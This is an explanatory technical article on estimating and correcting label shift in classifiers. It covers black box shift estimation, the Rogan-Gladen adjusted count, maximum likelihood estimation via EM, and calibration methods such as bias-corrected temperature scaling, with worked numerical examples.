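# Estimating and correcting label shift by reweighting: black box shift estimation, maximum likelihood, and where they fail

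## What is label shift, and what can be learned about it without new labels?

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are between the data used to train a classifier and the data it meets later, while the examples within each class still look the same. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. For instance, a disease may become more frequent in winter, although patients who have it show the same signs as in summer. The later data usually arrive without labels, because nobody has yet established which patients are ill. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, traces work on estimating class proportions from such data back to at least 1966.

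*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces label shift with an invented clinic. In August, a team trains a model to predict pneumonia from the previous year's chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the diagnosis, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients too. In January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed. The team now needs to know whether the model is still accurate and how many patients really have pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues suspect that more than 5% do, because a model trained when pneumonia was very rare will tend to predict "no" in doubtful cases.

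Something close to this happened in American hospitals in 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left a sicker group of patients, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so the rise could reflect more sepsis, more false alarms or both.

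Some vocabulary makes the question precise. The *source* is the distribution that supplied the labelled data (last year's patients), and the *target* is the later one, from which only unlabelled inputs are available (January's). The *prevalence* of a class is the proportion of cases that belong to it. The *importance weight* of a class y is its target prevalence divided by its source prevalence:

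w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y)

If the true rate of pneumonia in January were 5%, the weight for pneumonia would be 50 and the weight for everyone else about 0.95.

Lipton and colleagues separate three tasks. Detection means determining only whether the distribution has changed. Estimation means finding the new prevalences or the equivalent weights. Correction means adjusting the model so that it performs well on the target. In practice, people often attempt none of these. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, reviewed 53 recent papers that used the same public medical images as their own study, and found only one that explicitly mentioned re-calibrating the model. Prevalence can change for ordinary reasons, such as season, geography or how a study recruited its patients. Sometimes developers cause the shift themselves by training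 on equal numbers of each class when the classes are far from equally common in the clinic.

### Which part of the distribution moves

Write x for the input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x,y), the probability of meeting that input together with that label, splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x|y) describes what cases of class y look like, and p(y|x) gives the chance that a case that looks like x has label y.

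Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays fixed. Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, but the probability of each diagnosis given a particular X-ray stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed or, where the label causes the input, a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. They consider the problem impossible to solve when both distributions in either pair change at once.

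Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another, and label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift and global drift. Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged but changes p(y|x). Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month but much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even though the same proportion of pneumonia patients cough. A loose definition of concept shift as any change in p(y|x) therefore includes label shift.

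The fixed factor is what makes reweighting work. Let h(x,y) be any quantity that one can compute for a labelled case, for example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Its average over the target is the average within each class, combined in the target's proportions. Label shift keeps the within-class averages the same, so only the proportions need replacing, and p_t(y) equals w(y) p_s(y):

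E_target[h] = Σ_y p_t(y) E[h | y] = Σ_y w(y) p_s(y) E[h | y] = E_source[w(y) h]

The right-hand side involves only labelled source data and the weights. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the identity with h as the training loss, so that a model trained on weighted source cases minimises its expected loss on the target. This requires the weights, which cannot be computed directly because the target has no labels.

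### When the assumption is reasonable

The usual argument for assuming label shift is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. Suppose a classifier predicts a cause from its effect, as in the paper's example of handwritten digits, where the intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. If people start writing 7s more often, there is no reason to think that 7s will look different, so the result is label shift. If the classifier predicts an effect from its cause, the same reasoning yields covariate shift. Diagnosis seems to be a case of label shift, since diseases cause symptoms.

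This argument rests on plausibility, and Schölkopf and colleagues say openly that they prove no theorems. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the input and the label. Having no reason to expect a second change doesn't rule one out. For example, a winter outbreak might bring more pneumonia and also a different mix of pneumonia types, which look different on an X-ray.

It can also be hard to tell whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would be the same, so the disease is a cause of the image. If a dermatologist labeled the lesion "suspicious" by eye, editing the image would have changed the label, so the image is the cause. Labels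 taken from radiology reports are ambiguous, because the radiologist may have relied on the scan, on blood tests or on both. In the pneumonia example, the label records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia, so if the physician relied mostly on the X-ray, this textbook example fits the definition of label shift less well than it appears to.

Fraud is another doubtful case. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, list it among the everyday settings for label shift, while Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat credit card fraud as a problem in which the user's behaviour determines the label. Zhang and colleagues write that patterns of fraudulent activity shift, but if those patterns change, then p(x|y) has changed.

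### A classifier that starts to flag more cases

Take a source in which 10% of cases are positive. A classifier catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. Its *confusion matrix*, the table of how often each prediction occurs together with each true class, looks like this on labelled source data:

| | Truly negative | Truly positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
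| Flagged | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The entries are shares of all cases. The classifier flags 17% of the source although only 10% is positive, because the large negative class produces many false alarms. Of the flagged cases, 0.08/0.17, or 47%, are truly positive. Godau and colleagues illustrate their paper with a tumour classifier that has the same two rates. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a common summary of accuracy that reaches 1 for perfect prediction, falls from 0.70 on balanced data to 0.56 where one case in ten is malignant, even though the classifier is unchanged.

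Now the classifier goes to work on the target, and it flags 24%. What does that mean?

Without an assumption about what changed, a flag rate of 24% is consistent with many different prevalences. Prevalence could still be 10% if a new scanner has raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 17.8%, since 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.178 is about 0.24. Prevalence would instead have risen to about 13% if 47% of flagged cases and 2.4% of unflagged cases are still positive, as expected under covariate shift if the flag were the only information about each case. Under label shift, the classifier still flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives in the target, which implies a higher prevalence still. Black box shift estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, finds that prevalence by solving a linear system in the confusion matrix.

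Looking at the full inputs instead of the flags does not remove the difficulty. Tasche makes the general point that two joint distributions of inputs and labels with the same input distribution are indistinguishable from inputs alone, so the problem has no unique answer until one restricts which joint distributions are possible. Covariate shift is especially hard to rule out. As long as the target contains no kind of input that was absent from the source, one can always combine the old p(y|x) with the new inputs to get a joint distribution that fits the unlabeled target data.

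A wrong guess about the type of shift can cause more than a small error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that some pairs of tasks look the same in all the available data, yet reweighting the source greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. Their result concerns weights chosen to match the target's inputs, which is the remedy for covariate shift, but the same lesson applies to label shift: unlabelled data can't show whether reweighting is the right remedy.

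### What BBSE needs

Lipton and colleagues state three conditions. The first is label shift itself, which means that p(x|y) is the same in source and target. A fixed classifier's predictions depend only on x, so its rates of hits and false alarms within each class also stay the same.

The second assumption is that every class present in the target also occurs in the source. A class absent from the source would need an infinite weight, and there would be no labeled examples to learn it from. The method therefore can't handle a disease that is missing from the source data, however many X-rays the target hospital collects.

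The third is that the confusion matrix is invertible, so different class proportions always produce different proportions of predictions. With two classes, this only requires the classifier to flag positives and negatives at different rates. Here the rates are 80% and 10%, and the determinant of the matrix is 0.81 × 0.08 − 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.063, well above zero. The condition fails for a classifier that always gives the same answer, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out, and for one that flags 17% of each class at random, because the proportion that either one flags would stay the same if prevalence doubled.

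The classifier does not have to be accurate, or even calibrated. A classifier that outputs probabilities is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of being positive are positive. For several classes, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter version called canonical calibration, which requires that among all inputs given the same vector of predicted probabilities, the true class frequencies match that vector. Neural networks tend to fall short of this unless they are adjusted after training. Maximum likelihood, the other main approach to estimation, depends on calibration in a way that BBSE does not. A calibrated model can still be useless. One that gave every source patient a 10% chance could be perfectly calibrated on the source data, but it would not help a doctor distinguish between patients, and its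 confusion matrix would not be invertible.

One can build the confusion matrix from the classifier's top predictions (a "hard" matrix) or from its predicted probabilities (a "soft" one). If a rare class is never the top prediction, its row in the hard matrix is all zeros and the matrix can't be inverted. The soft matrix may still be invertible because the classifier gives the class some probability.

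With four or more classes, invertibility can fail even when the classifier predicts each class more often for its true members than for members of any other class. Lipton and colleagues say this condition guarantees invertibility, but it is only a fair rule of thumb. For example, four classes could be arranged in a ring, with the classifier predicting the correct class 40% of the time, each neighbour 25% and the opposite class 10%. An equal mix of classes 1 and 3 then yields each prediction a quarter of the time, as does an equal mix of 2 and 4. The predictions alone can't distinguish these two targets, however much unlabelled data there is. Labelled source data would reveal the problem before deployment.

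## How does BBSE recover the new class proportions from an imperfect classifier?

BBSE uses labelled source data to measure how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. If label shift holds, these error rates are the same in the target data, so BBSE can work backwards from the proportions of predicted classes to the proportions of true classes.

### From predictions to weights

Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction. The classifier computes ŷ from x alone, so the label can influence the prediction only through x. Averaging over the inputs of one class gives

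p(ŷ | y) = Σ_x p(ŷ | x) p(x | y)

The first factor is the classifier itself, which nobody has changed. The second is the factor that label shift holds fixed. The left-hand side is therefore the same in source and target:

p_t(ŷ | y) = p_s(ŷ | y)

This is the first lemma of Lipton and colleagues, and the derivation uses the label shift assumption nowhere else. The law of total probability does the rest. The share of target cases that receive a given prediction is a sum over the classes, each contributing its prevalence times its rate of that prediction:

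p_t(ŷ) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ | y) p_t(y) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ, y) w(y)

The last step multiplies and divides by p_s(y), which turns the conditional rates into the joint frequencies of the confusion matrix and the target prevalences into weights. There is one such equation for each possible prediction and one unknown weight for each class. Let μ be the list of prediction shares in the target and C the confusion matrix. Then

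μ = C w, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

Both ingredients are available. C comes from labelled source data, and μ comes from running the classifier on the unlabelled target and counting.

In the running example, the classifier flags 24% of the target and leaves 76% unflagged. With w₀ for the negatives and w₁ for the positives, the two equations are

0.76 = 0.81 w₀ + 0.02 w₁
0.24 = 0.09 w₀ + 0.08 w₁

The solution is w₀ = 0.889 and w₁ = 2. Multiplying by the source prevalences of 90% and 10% gives a target that is 80% negative and 20% positive, so the condition has become twice as common. With only two classes there is a shortcut. If π is the new prevalence, the flag rate must equal 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), and therefore

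π = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

### Why the raw count of flags is wrong

The flag rate, here 24%, overestimates prevalence. Among 100 target patients, the classifier correctly flags 16, misses 4 and raises 8 false alarms, so it flags 24 when only 20 are positive. In the source, it flagged 17% when 10% were positive. Subtracting that 7-point excess from 24% would give 17%, which is too low, because the excess shrinks as the negatives who produce the false alarms become fewer.

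For this classifier, each extra percentage point of prevalence adds only 0.7 points to the flag rate, so the flag rate equals the prevalence only when the prevalence is one third. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, shows that every classifier gives the right count at some prevalence, and compares this to a stopped clock.

In the pneumonia clinic, the error went the other way. The model flagged 0.1% of patients when 0.1% had the disease, so the number of misses equalled the number of false alarms. If it caught half of the pneumonia cases and flagged 5% of patients in January, the formula gives a true rate of about 9.9%, which is consistent with Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that 5% was too low.

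Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, measured the problem on 21 text classification tasks. He varied the number of positive and negative training examples separately from the share of positives in the test set. With the test set fixed at 20% positive, more training data did not bring the raw count to 20%, and neither did training on data that was also 20% positive. The raw count came closest when about 30% of the training examples were positive. The corrected count converged to 20% as the number of positive training examples grew, but it was well below 20% with only 10 of them.

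### Why bias and miscalibration do no harm

For the formula to work, the classifier's error rates must be known and stable, but they can be high. Suppose we lower the threshold in the running example until the classifier catches 95% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. It would now flag 51% of the target, which is far too much, but (0.51 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) is still 20%. Forman noticed that the formula also works, without modification, for a classifier whose outputs are reversed. That classifier would flag 20% of positives, 90% of negatives and 76% of the target, and (0.76 − 0.90)/(0.20 − 0.90) is again 20%.

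The lemma holds for any fixed function of x, so the average predicted probability can replace the count of flags, as in the soft version of BBSE. Suppose the predicted chance of being positive averages 0.60 among true positives and 0.15 among true negatives. On the source these probabilities average 19.5%, nearly twice the true prevalence, so the classifier is badly calibrated. On the target they average 24%, and (0.24 − 0.15)/(0.60 − 0.15) recovers the target prevalence of 20%. Even a classifier that was well calibrated on the source would need the correction, because, as Forman points out, probabilities calibrated for one class distribution lose their calibration when the distribution changes.

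Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, put the hard and soft versions into one formula for two classes, which they call the ratio estimator. For any function g of the input, the estimated prevalence is

π = (average of g over the target − average of g over source negatives) / (average of g over source positives − average of g over source negatives)

The estimator is called hard if g is a classifier's 0-or-1 output and soft if g is a probability. Vaz and colleagues also show that the estimator works without full label shift, as long as the distribution of g(x) within each class stays the same. For example, if a new scanner changed every image a little, the estimate would still be right if the classifier's outputs kept the same distribution among sick patients and among healthy patients.

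The method is popular largely because it tolerates poor calibration. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, call the confusion matrix approach the most widely adopted one for this reason. But a poor classifier can still make the estimate noisy. When the two flag rates are close together, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies sampling noise. Lipton and colleagues quantify this effect in their error bound.

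### An old formula

Lipton and colleagues write that they learned of the estimator's antecedents in epidemiology only after submitting their paper. They cite Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). Epidemiologists face the same problem with a medical test in place of the classifier. The test's sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

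Today they usually name the correction after Rogan and Gladen, whose *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warned that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment:

prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Since 1 − specificity is the false alarm rate, this is the two-class shortcut in different notation. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity is based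 on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

Machine learning researchers used other names for the formula. Forman called it the "adjusted count" and derived it by splitting the observed positives into true and false ones. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) had already presented the version for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They called it the confusion matrix method, described it as the standard procedure and credited it to statistics textbooks by McLachlan. They used it as the baseline for their own proposal, an early form of the maximum likelihood method.

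The baseline, the confusion matrix method, was generally less accurate than Saerens and colleagues' own method. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1% on average, and their own method estimated 14.7%. When that class made up 90%, the average estimates were 80.9% and 85.6%. On three medical data sets, each with a true prevalence of 20%, the confusion matrix method estimated 31.3% for diabetes, 26.2% for breast cancer and 21.5% for liver disorders. It was more accurate than their method only for liver disorders.

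Tasche found similarly uneven results in the literature up to 2016. Two studies reported good results for the method, two reported unsatisfactory ones and four had mixed findings. Most if not all of these studies simulated label shift under controlled conditions, so failures of the label shift assumption can't explain the uneven results. Researchers had identified other causes, including imbalanced training data and inaccurate estimates of the classifier's error rates.

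The equation w = C⁻¹μ was known before 2018. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) treats BBSE, the adjusted count and the ratio estimator as one family of closely related algorithms. Lipton and colleagues contributed a proof, for any number of classes, that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as the samples grow, and a bound on the error for finite samples. They also showed how to use the estimator to detect shift and retrain the classifier.

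They also argue that BBSE handles high-dimensional inputs better than several earlier machine learning methods, which had to model p(x|y). That is very hard when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. BBSE uses only the classifier's prediction for each image, so the number of quantities to estimate depends on the number of classes, not the size of the image. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described BBSE and maximum likelihood as the two state-of-the-art ways to estimate label shift from a trained classifier's outputs.

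### Running it on real data

The algorithm of Lipton and colleagues randomly splits the labelled source data into two halves, then trains the classifier on one and estimates the confusion matrix from the other. The split matters because classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on the examples they were trained on. Suppose the classifier in the running example caught 95% of positives in its own training data and wrongly flagged only 2% of negatives. Using those rates would give an estimate of (0.24 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 23.7%, which is almost the same as the uncorrected 24%.

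Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training set. The resulting estimates were pulled towards 50%, which they attribute to a bias in the network. That is probably part of the explanation, since their own method showed some of the same pull. But a confusion matrix that overstates the classifier's accuracy would also push the estimates towards 50%.

Splitting the labelled data leaves less for training the classifier and for estimating the confusion matrix, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes BBSE worse than the baseline when the data set is extremely small. Cross-validation is one way to avoid this. Forman divided the training data into parts (50 in his experiments), tested each part with a classifier trained on all the others, and pooled the results. Another option is to use the same data for both purposes and accept some bias, which Lipton and colleagues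 expect to be small but don't know how to quantify. No split is needed if a classifier trained on older data is already in use, because all the new labelled data can go into the confusion matrix.

With finite samples, the solution can also contain negative weights. If the classifier in the running example flagged only 9% of a different target sample, the formula would give a prevalence of (0.09 − 0.10)/0.70, or −1.4%, and a weight of −0.14 for the positives. This can happen by chance alone, since in a sample of 1,000 patients with no positives, the classifier would flag 100 on average but could easily flag 90.

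A negative weight breaks retraining, because minimising the weighted loss then means making the loss on that class as large as possible, and the loss has no upper limit. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. In this example, that leaves a target with 0% positives and 101.4% negatives. The excess doesn't affect retraining, which depends only on the ratios between weights, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the prevalences. Forman limits the estimated count to between zero and the total number of cases. Vaz and colleagues take the nearest set of proportions that are non-negative and add up to one, and they show that without some such limit the estimate can have infinite variance. Li and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that are compatible with the data, given the margins of error, instead of inverting the matrix.

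An impossible estimate can still be informative, however. Edwards and colleagues point out that no prevalence could produce the observed share of positives at the assumed error rates. If the estimate is only just below zero, chance is a reasonable explanation. If it is far below zero in a large sample, the error rates probably don't apply to the target, and replacing the estimate with zero hides the evidence of this.

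### When the matrix is nearly singular

If the confusion matrix C is close to non-invertible, small errors in μ produce large errors in w. With a two-class classifier that flags 30% of positives and 25% of negatives, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated prevalence. For more classes, the usual measure of how close C is to non-invertible is its smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which C scales the length of any vector. If this value is below a threshold chosen in advance, Lipton and colleagues' algorithm sets every weight to 1, which leaves the classifier uncorrected. The value depends only on labelled source data, so Lipton and colleagues also suggest using it to choose between classifiers before deployment.

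One remedy is to use the soft matrix, which helps when a rare class is never the top prediction. Another is to merge classes. In the example of four classes in a ring, the individual proportions can't be recovered, but merging neighbours works. If classes 1 and 2 form one group and classes 3 and 4 the other, the classifier predicts the first group for 65% of its members (40% for the correct class plus 25% for its neighbour) and for 35% of the others, so the two-class formula applies. Merging opposite classes would not help, because the classifier would then predict each group half the time whatever the true class.

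Lipton and colleagues also suggest the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for C⁻¹ that exists for every matrix. When many sets of weights fit the predictions equally well, it selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, whether or not they are the true weights. Suppose the four classes in the ring were equally common in the source, and the target contains only classes 1 and 3 in equal parts. The true weights are 2, 0, 2 and 0, but the pseudo-inverse returns 1, 1, 1 and 1, which would mean no shift.

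### The comparison with kernel mean matching

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE against kernel mean matching, in a version for label shift that Kun Zhang, Schölkopf and two co-authors had published in 2013. Both methods assume label shift and estimate the same weights, but BBSE finds weights that make the source predictions match the target predictions, while kernel mean matching does this with the inputs themselves. It compares inputs using a kernel, a similarity formula that the user chooses in advance, whereas BBSE relies on a classifier that has learned from the labels which features matter.

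The test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The source contained all ten digits equally often. Lipton and colleagues drew the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter alpha set to 0.1, 1 or 10. Smaller values produce larger shifts. At 0.1, one or two digits usually make up most of the target, while at 10 most digits stay within a few percentage points of their original 10%. Elsewhere in the paper, they simulated a "tweak-one" shift, which gives one class a chosen probability and divides the rest evenly, and a "knock-out" shift, which deletes a fraction of one class from the source.

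For BBSE, Lipton and colleagues trained a small neural network on half of the labelled data and used the other half to estimate the weights. Kernel mean matching needs no classifier, so they gave it all the labelled data. They ran the original authors' code for this method and set the kernel's width by a standard rule. They measured the squared error of the weights, and the accuracy of a classifier retrained with those weights, on data sets of increasing size.

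Kernel mean matching soon required too much computation as the sample grew. It builds and inverts a matrix of similarities between every pair of examples, and the work grows with the cube of their number, so doubling the data takes about eight times as long. Lipton and colleagues could run it on at most about 8,000 examples. Within that range, the error curves suggested that it converges more slowly than BBSE by a polynomial factor, meaning that the ratio of its error to BBSE's grows as a power of the sample size.

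The comparison does not settle which method is more accurate. It covers one easy data set and only 5 runs of the kernel method against 20 of BBSE, and a different kernel might have done better. The shifts were also simulated by resampling whole classes, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The evidence that BBSE needs less computation is much stronger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Lipton and colleagues could not run the kernel method and compared BBSE only with an uncorrected classifier.

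## How does the maximum likelihood method work, and why does it need calibrated probabilities?

Maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS) chooses the class proportions that make the unlabelled target inputs most probable. It uses the classifier's probabilities for each input, whereas hard BBSE only counts predicted classes. In MLLS, a patient with a 45% chance of being positive therefore affects the estimate differently from one with a 5% chance, even if the classifier predicts negative for both. MLLS only works well if these probabilities are close to correct.

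### The objective

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the same within-class distributions as before, in new proportions:

p_t(x) = Σ_y p(x|y) p_t(y)

Nobody can write down p(x|y) for an X-ray, but Bayes' rule replaces it with p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y). Since w(y) is p_t(y) / p_s(y), the mixture becomes

p_t(x) = p_s(x) Σ_y p_s(y|x) w(y)

Let f(x) be the classifier's list of predicted probabilities, used as a stand-in for p_s(y|x). The sum is then f(x)·w: multiply each class's predicted probability by its weight and add up the results. The likelihood of a target sample is the product of p_t(x) over all its inputs. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and the factor p_s(x) drops out because it does not depend on the weights. For m target inputs, MLLS therefore picks the w that maximises

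(1/m) Σ_i log( f(x_i)·w )

The weights must be non-negative, and Σ_y p_s(y) w(y) must equal 1 so that the target proportions add up to 100%.

In the running example, 10% of the source is positive and the classifier flags 24% of the target. The calibrated probability of being positive is 0.471 for a flagged case and 0.024 for an unflagged one. The objective is 0 at a target prevalence of 10%, 0.0158 at 20% and 0.0038 at 30%. It peaks at exactly 20% because the expected flag rate there equals the observed 24%. BBSE also gives 20%. But on the sample in which the classifier flagged only 9% of cases, BBSE gave a prevalence of −1.4%, while MLLS stops at 0%.

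### The EM algorithm

Saerens and colleagues maximised the likelihood with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for problems where part of the data, here the labels, is missing. Many papers call the whole method EM. Saerens and Decaestecker recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022) that the work began with satellite images. They wanted to assign each pixel to one of 11 types of land cover, such as forest or road, but the shares of these types varied so much that a classifier trained on one map did not suit another.

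EM starts from the source prevalences and alternates two steps. The E step adjusts each case's probabilities to the current estimate q of the target prevalences:

new probability of y = [q(y) / p_s(y)] f_y(x) / Σ_j [q(j) / p_s(j)] f_j(x)

The M step averages these adjusted probabilities over the target, and the average becomes the new q.

In the running example, the first E step leaves the probabilities unchanged because q still equals the source prevalence of 10%. They average 0.24 × 0.471 + 0.76 × 0.024, or 13.1%. This would be the final answer under covariate shift, where the old probabilities still hold, but under label shift they are too low once prevalence rises. The second E step raises them to 0.547 for flagged cases and 0.032 for unflagged ones, which average 15.6%. The next three rounds give 17.3%, 18.4% and 19.1%, and the tenth gives 19.9%. The estimate settles at 20%, where the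 adjusted probabilities are 0.667 and 0.053 and their average equals the prevalence used to compute them.

Each round uses only the classifier's outputs, so the computing time depends on the number of cases and classes, not on the size of the images. The method converges faster when the classifier is more certain. If every probability were 0 or 1, one round would be enough. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in an experiment with artificial data.

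The E step multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Saerens and Decaestecker point out that if q assigns all cases to one class, it can't move away from that estimate. Starting from the source prevalences avoids this, since every class then begins above zero. A zero in the classifier's own output is harder to handle. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) includes a simulation with exactly calibrated probabilities, in which the classifier considered only a limited group of candidate labels for each input. When the group always contained the correct label, EM estimated the target proportions almost as accurately as counting the sample's true labels would. The estimate got worse as the group missed the correct label more often.

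### Why there are no false peaks

EM can't stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one if its starting point gives every class some weight. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might, though they never saw this happen. For each input, f(x)·w is a linear function of the weights. The log of a linear function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and the average of these logs over the inputs is concave too. The constraints on the weights are linear, so every point on a straight line between two allowed sets of weights is also allowed. Any local maximum of a concave function on such a set is a global one.

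du Plessis and Sugiyama (2012), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching*, made this point and noted that Saerens and colleagues had not recognised it. They also showed that EM amounts to mixing the source classes in whatever proportions bring the mixture closest to the target inputs, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, gave another proof of concavity and showed that EM reaches the global maximum. Any standard routine for concave problems would find it too.

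More than one target prevalence can still maximize the objective. For example, if a calibrated but uninformative model gives every patient a 10% chance of being positive, f(x)·w equals 1 for any target prevalence, so the objective is the same everywhere. EM then returns its starting value of 10%, which looks like evidence of no shift. BBSE fails visibly in this case because the confusion matrix has no inverse.

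### What happens when the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the classifier in the running example flags the same cases but is overconfident, giving flagged cases an 80% chance of being positive instead of 47.1%, and unflagged cases 1% instead of 2.4%. EM then estimates a target prevalence of 24.2%. Even on fresh source data, where the prevalence is still 10%, it estimates 16.3%. These errors arise because EM assumes the probabilities are correct. Soft BBSE checks the same probabilities against labelled data, and still returns 20% for the target.

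Moderate errors in the classifier's probabilities make EM's estimate moderately worse. Saerens and colleagues cut a small neural network's training set from 1,000 cases to 100. On artificial data, where they could compute the correct probabilities, the average error in the network's probabilities rose from 0.107 to 0.202. On test sets of 1,000 cases with a true prevalence of 20%, EM's estimate rose from 22.0% to 24.9%, and the confusion matrix method's rose from 24.7% to 28.5%. The comparison between the two methods favors EM, because the confusion matrix was computed on the network's own training data.

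Du Plessis and Sugiyama trained on even less data, ten examples per class, on six small data sets. EM was less accurate overall than methods that compare input distributions without first estimating class probabilities. This would be expected if 20 examples are too few to learn good probabilities. However, the methods that compare input distributions become impractical for large sets of images.

### Temperature scaling and its bias-corrected version

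Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that miscalibration can get worse even as the classification error falls. They recommended temperature scaling, which they called the simplest and fastest method and often the most effective. It divides the log of every predicted probability by one number T, the temperature, then exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. The method fits T on held-out labelled data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the model gives the true class a low probability.

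A single temperature can't correct a bias towards one class, because it never changes which class the model rates as more likely. In the overconfident example, it can lower the 80% prediction towards 50% but never below, and the correct probability is 47.1%. The best temperature is about 1.44, which turns 80% and 1% into 72% and 4%. The average prediction on the source then rises from 14.4% to 15.6%, although only 10% of cases are positive.

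Alexandari and colleagues found the same kind of bias on CIFAR-10. They compared the true class proportions with the average predictions on data that had not shifted, and the gap was significantly larger after temperature scaling than after methods that include a bias term for each class. Their proposal, Bias-Corrected Temperature Scaling (BCTS), adds these terms:

g_j(x) = exp( log f_j(x) / T + b_j ) / Σ_i exp( log f_i(x) / T + b_i )

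Here g_j(x) is the calibrated probability of class j, and b_j raises or lowers the score of that class for every input. A temperature of 1.67 and a bias of −0.95 for the positive class turn 80% and 1% into exactly 47.1% and 2.4%. On real data, BCTS won't correct every error, because it has only a temperature and one bias per class. But it does remove the average bias on the data used to fit it. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b_j is zero at the minimum, and that happens only when the average prediction for class j equals the share of cases in class j.

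Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss this bias because, in the form Guo and colleagues used, it compares confidence with accuracy only for the top predicted class. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut this error from 2.7 to 1.0 percentage points, but in a test with a large shift it reduced EM's median squared error only from 0.00795 to 0.00693. Alexandari and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood was a better guide to which calibration method would help. According to Garg and colleagues, MLLS converges to the true weights as the target sample grows if the confusion matrix is invertible and the classifier has canonical calibration, which BCTS only approximates.

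### Which source prevalence to use

The E step divides by the source prevalence p_s(y). Saerens and colleagues estimated it by counting the source labels, while Alexandari and colleagues averaged the classifier's calibrated predictions over held-out source data. If the predictions are biased, the two estimates differ, and the average prediction is the safer choice.

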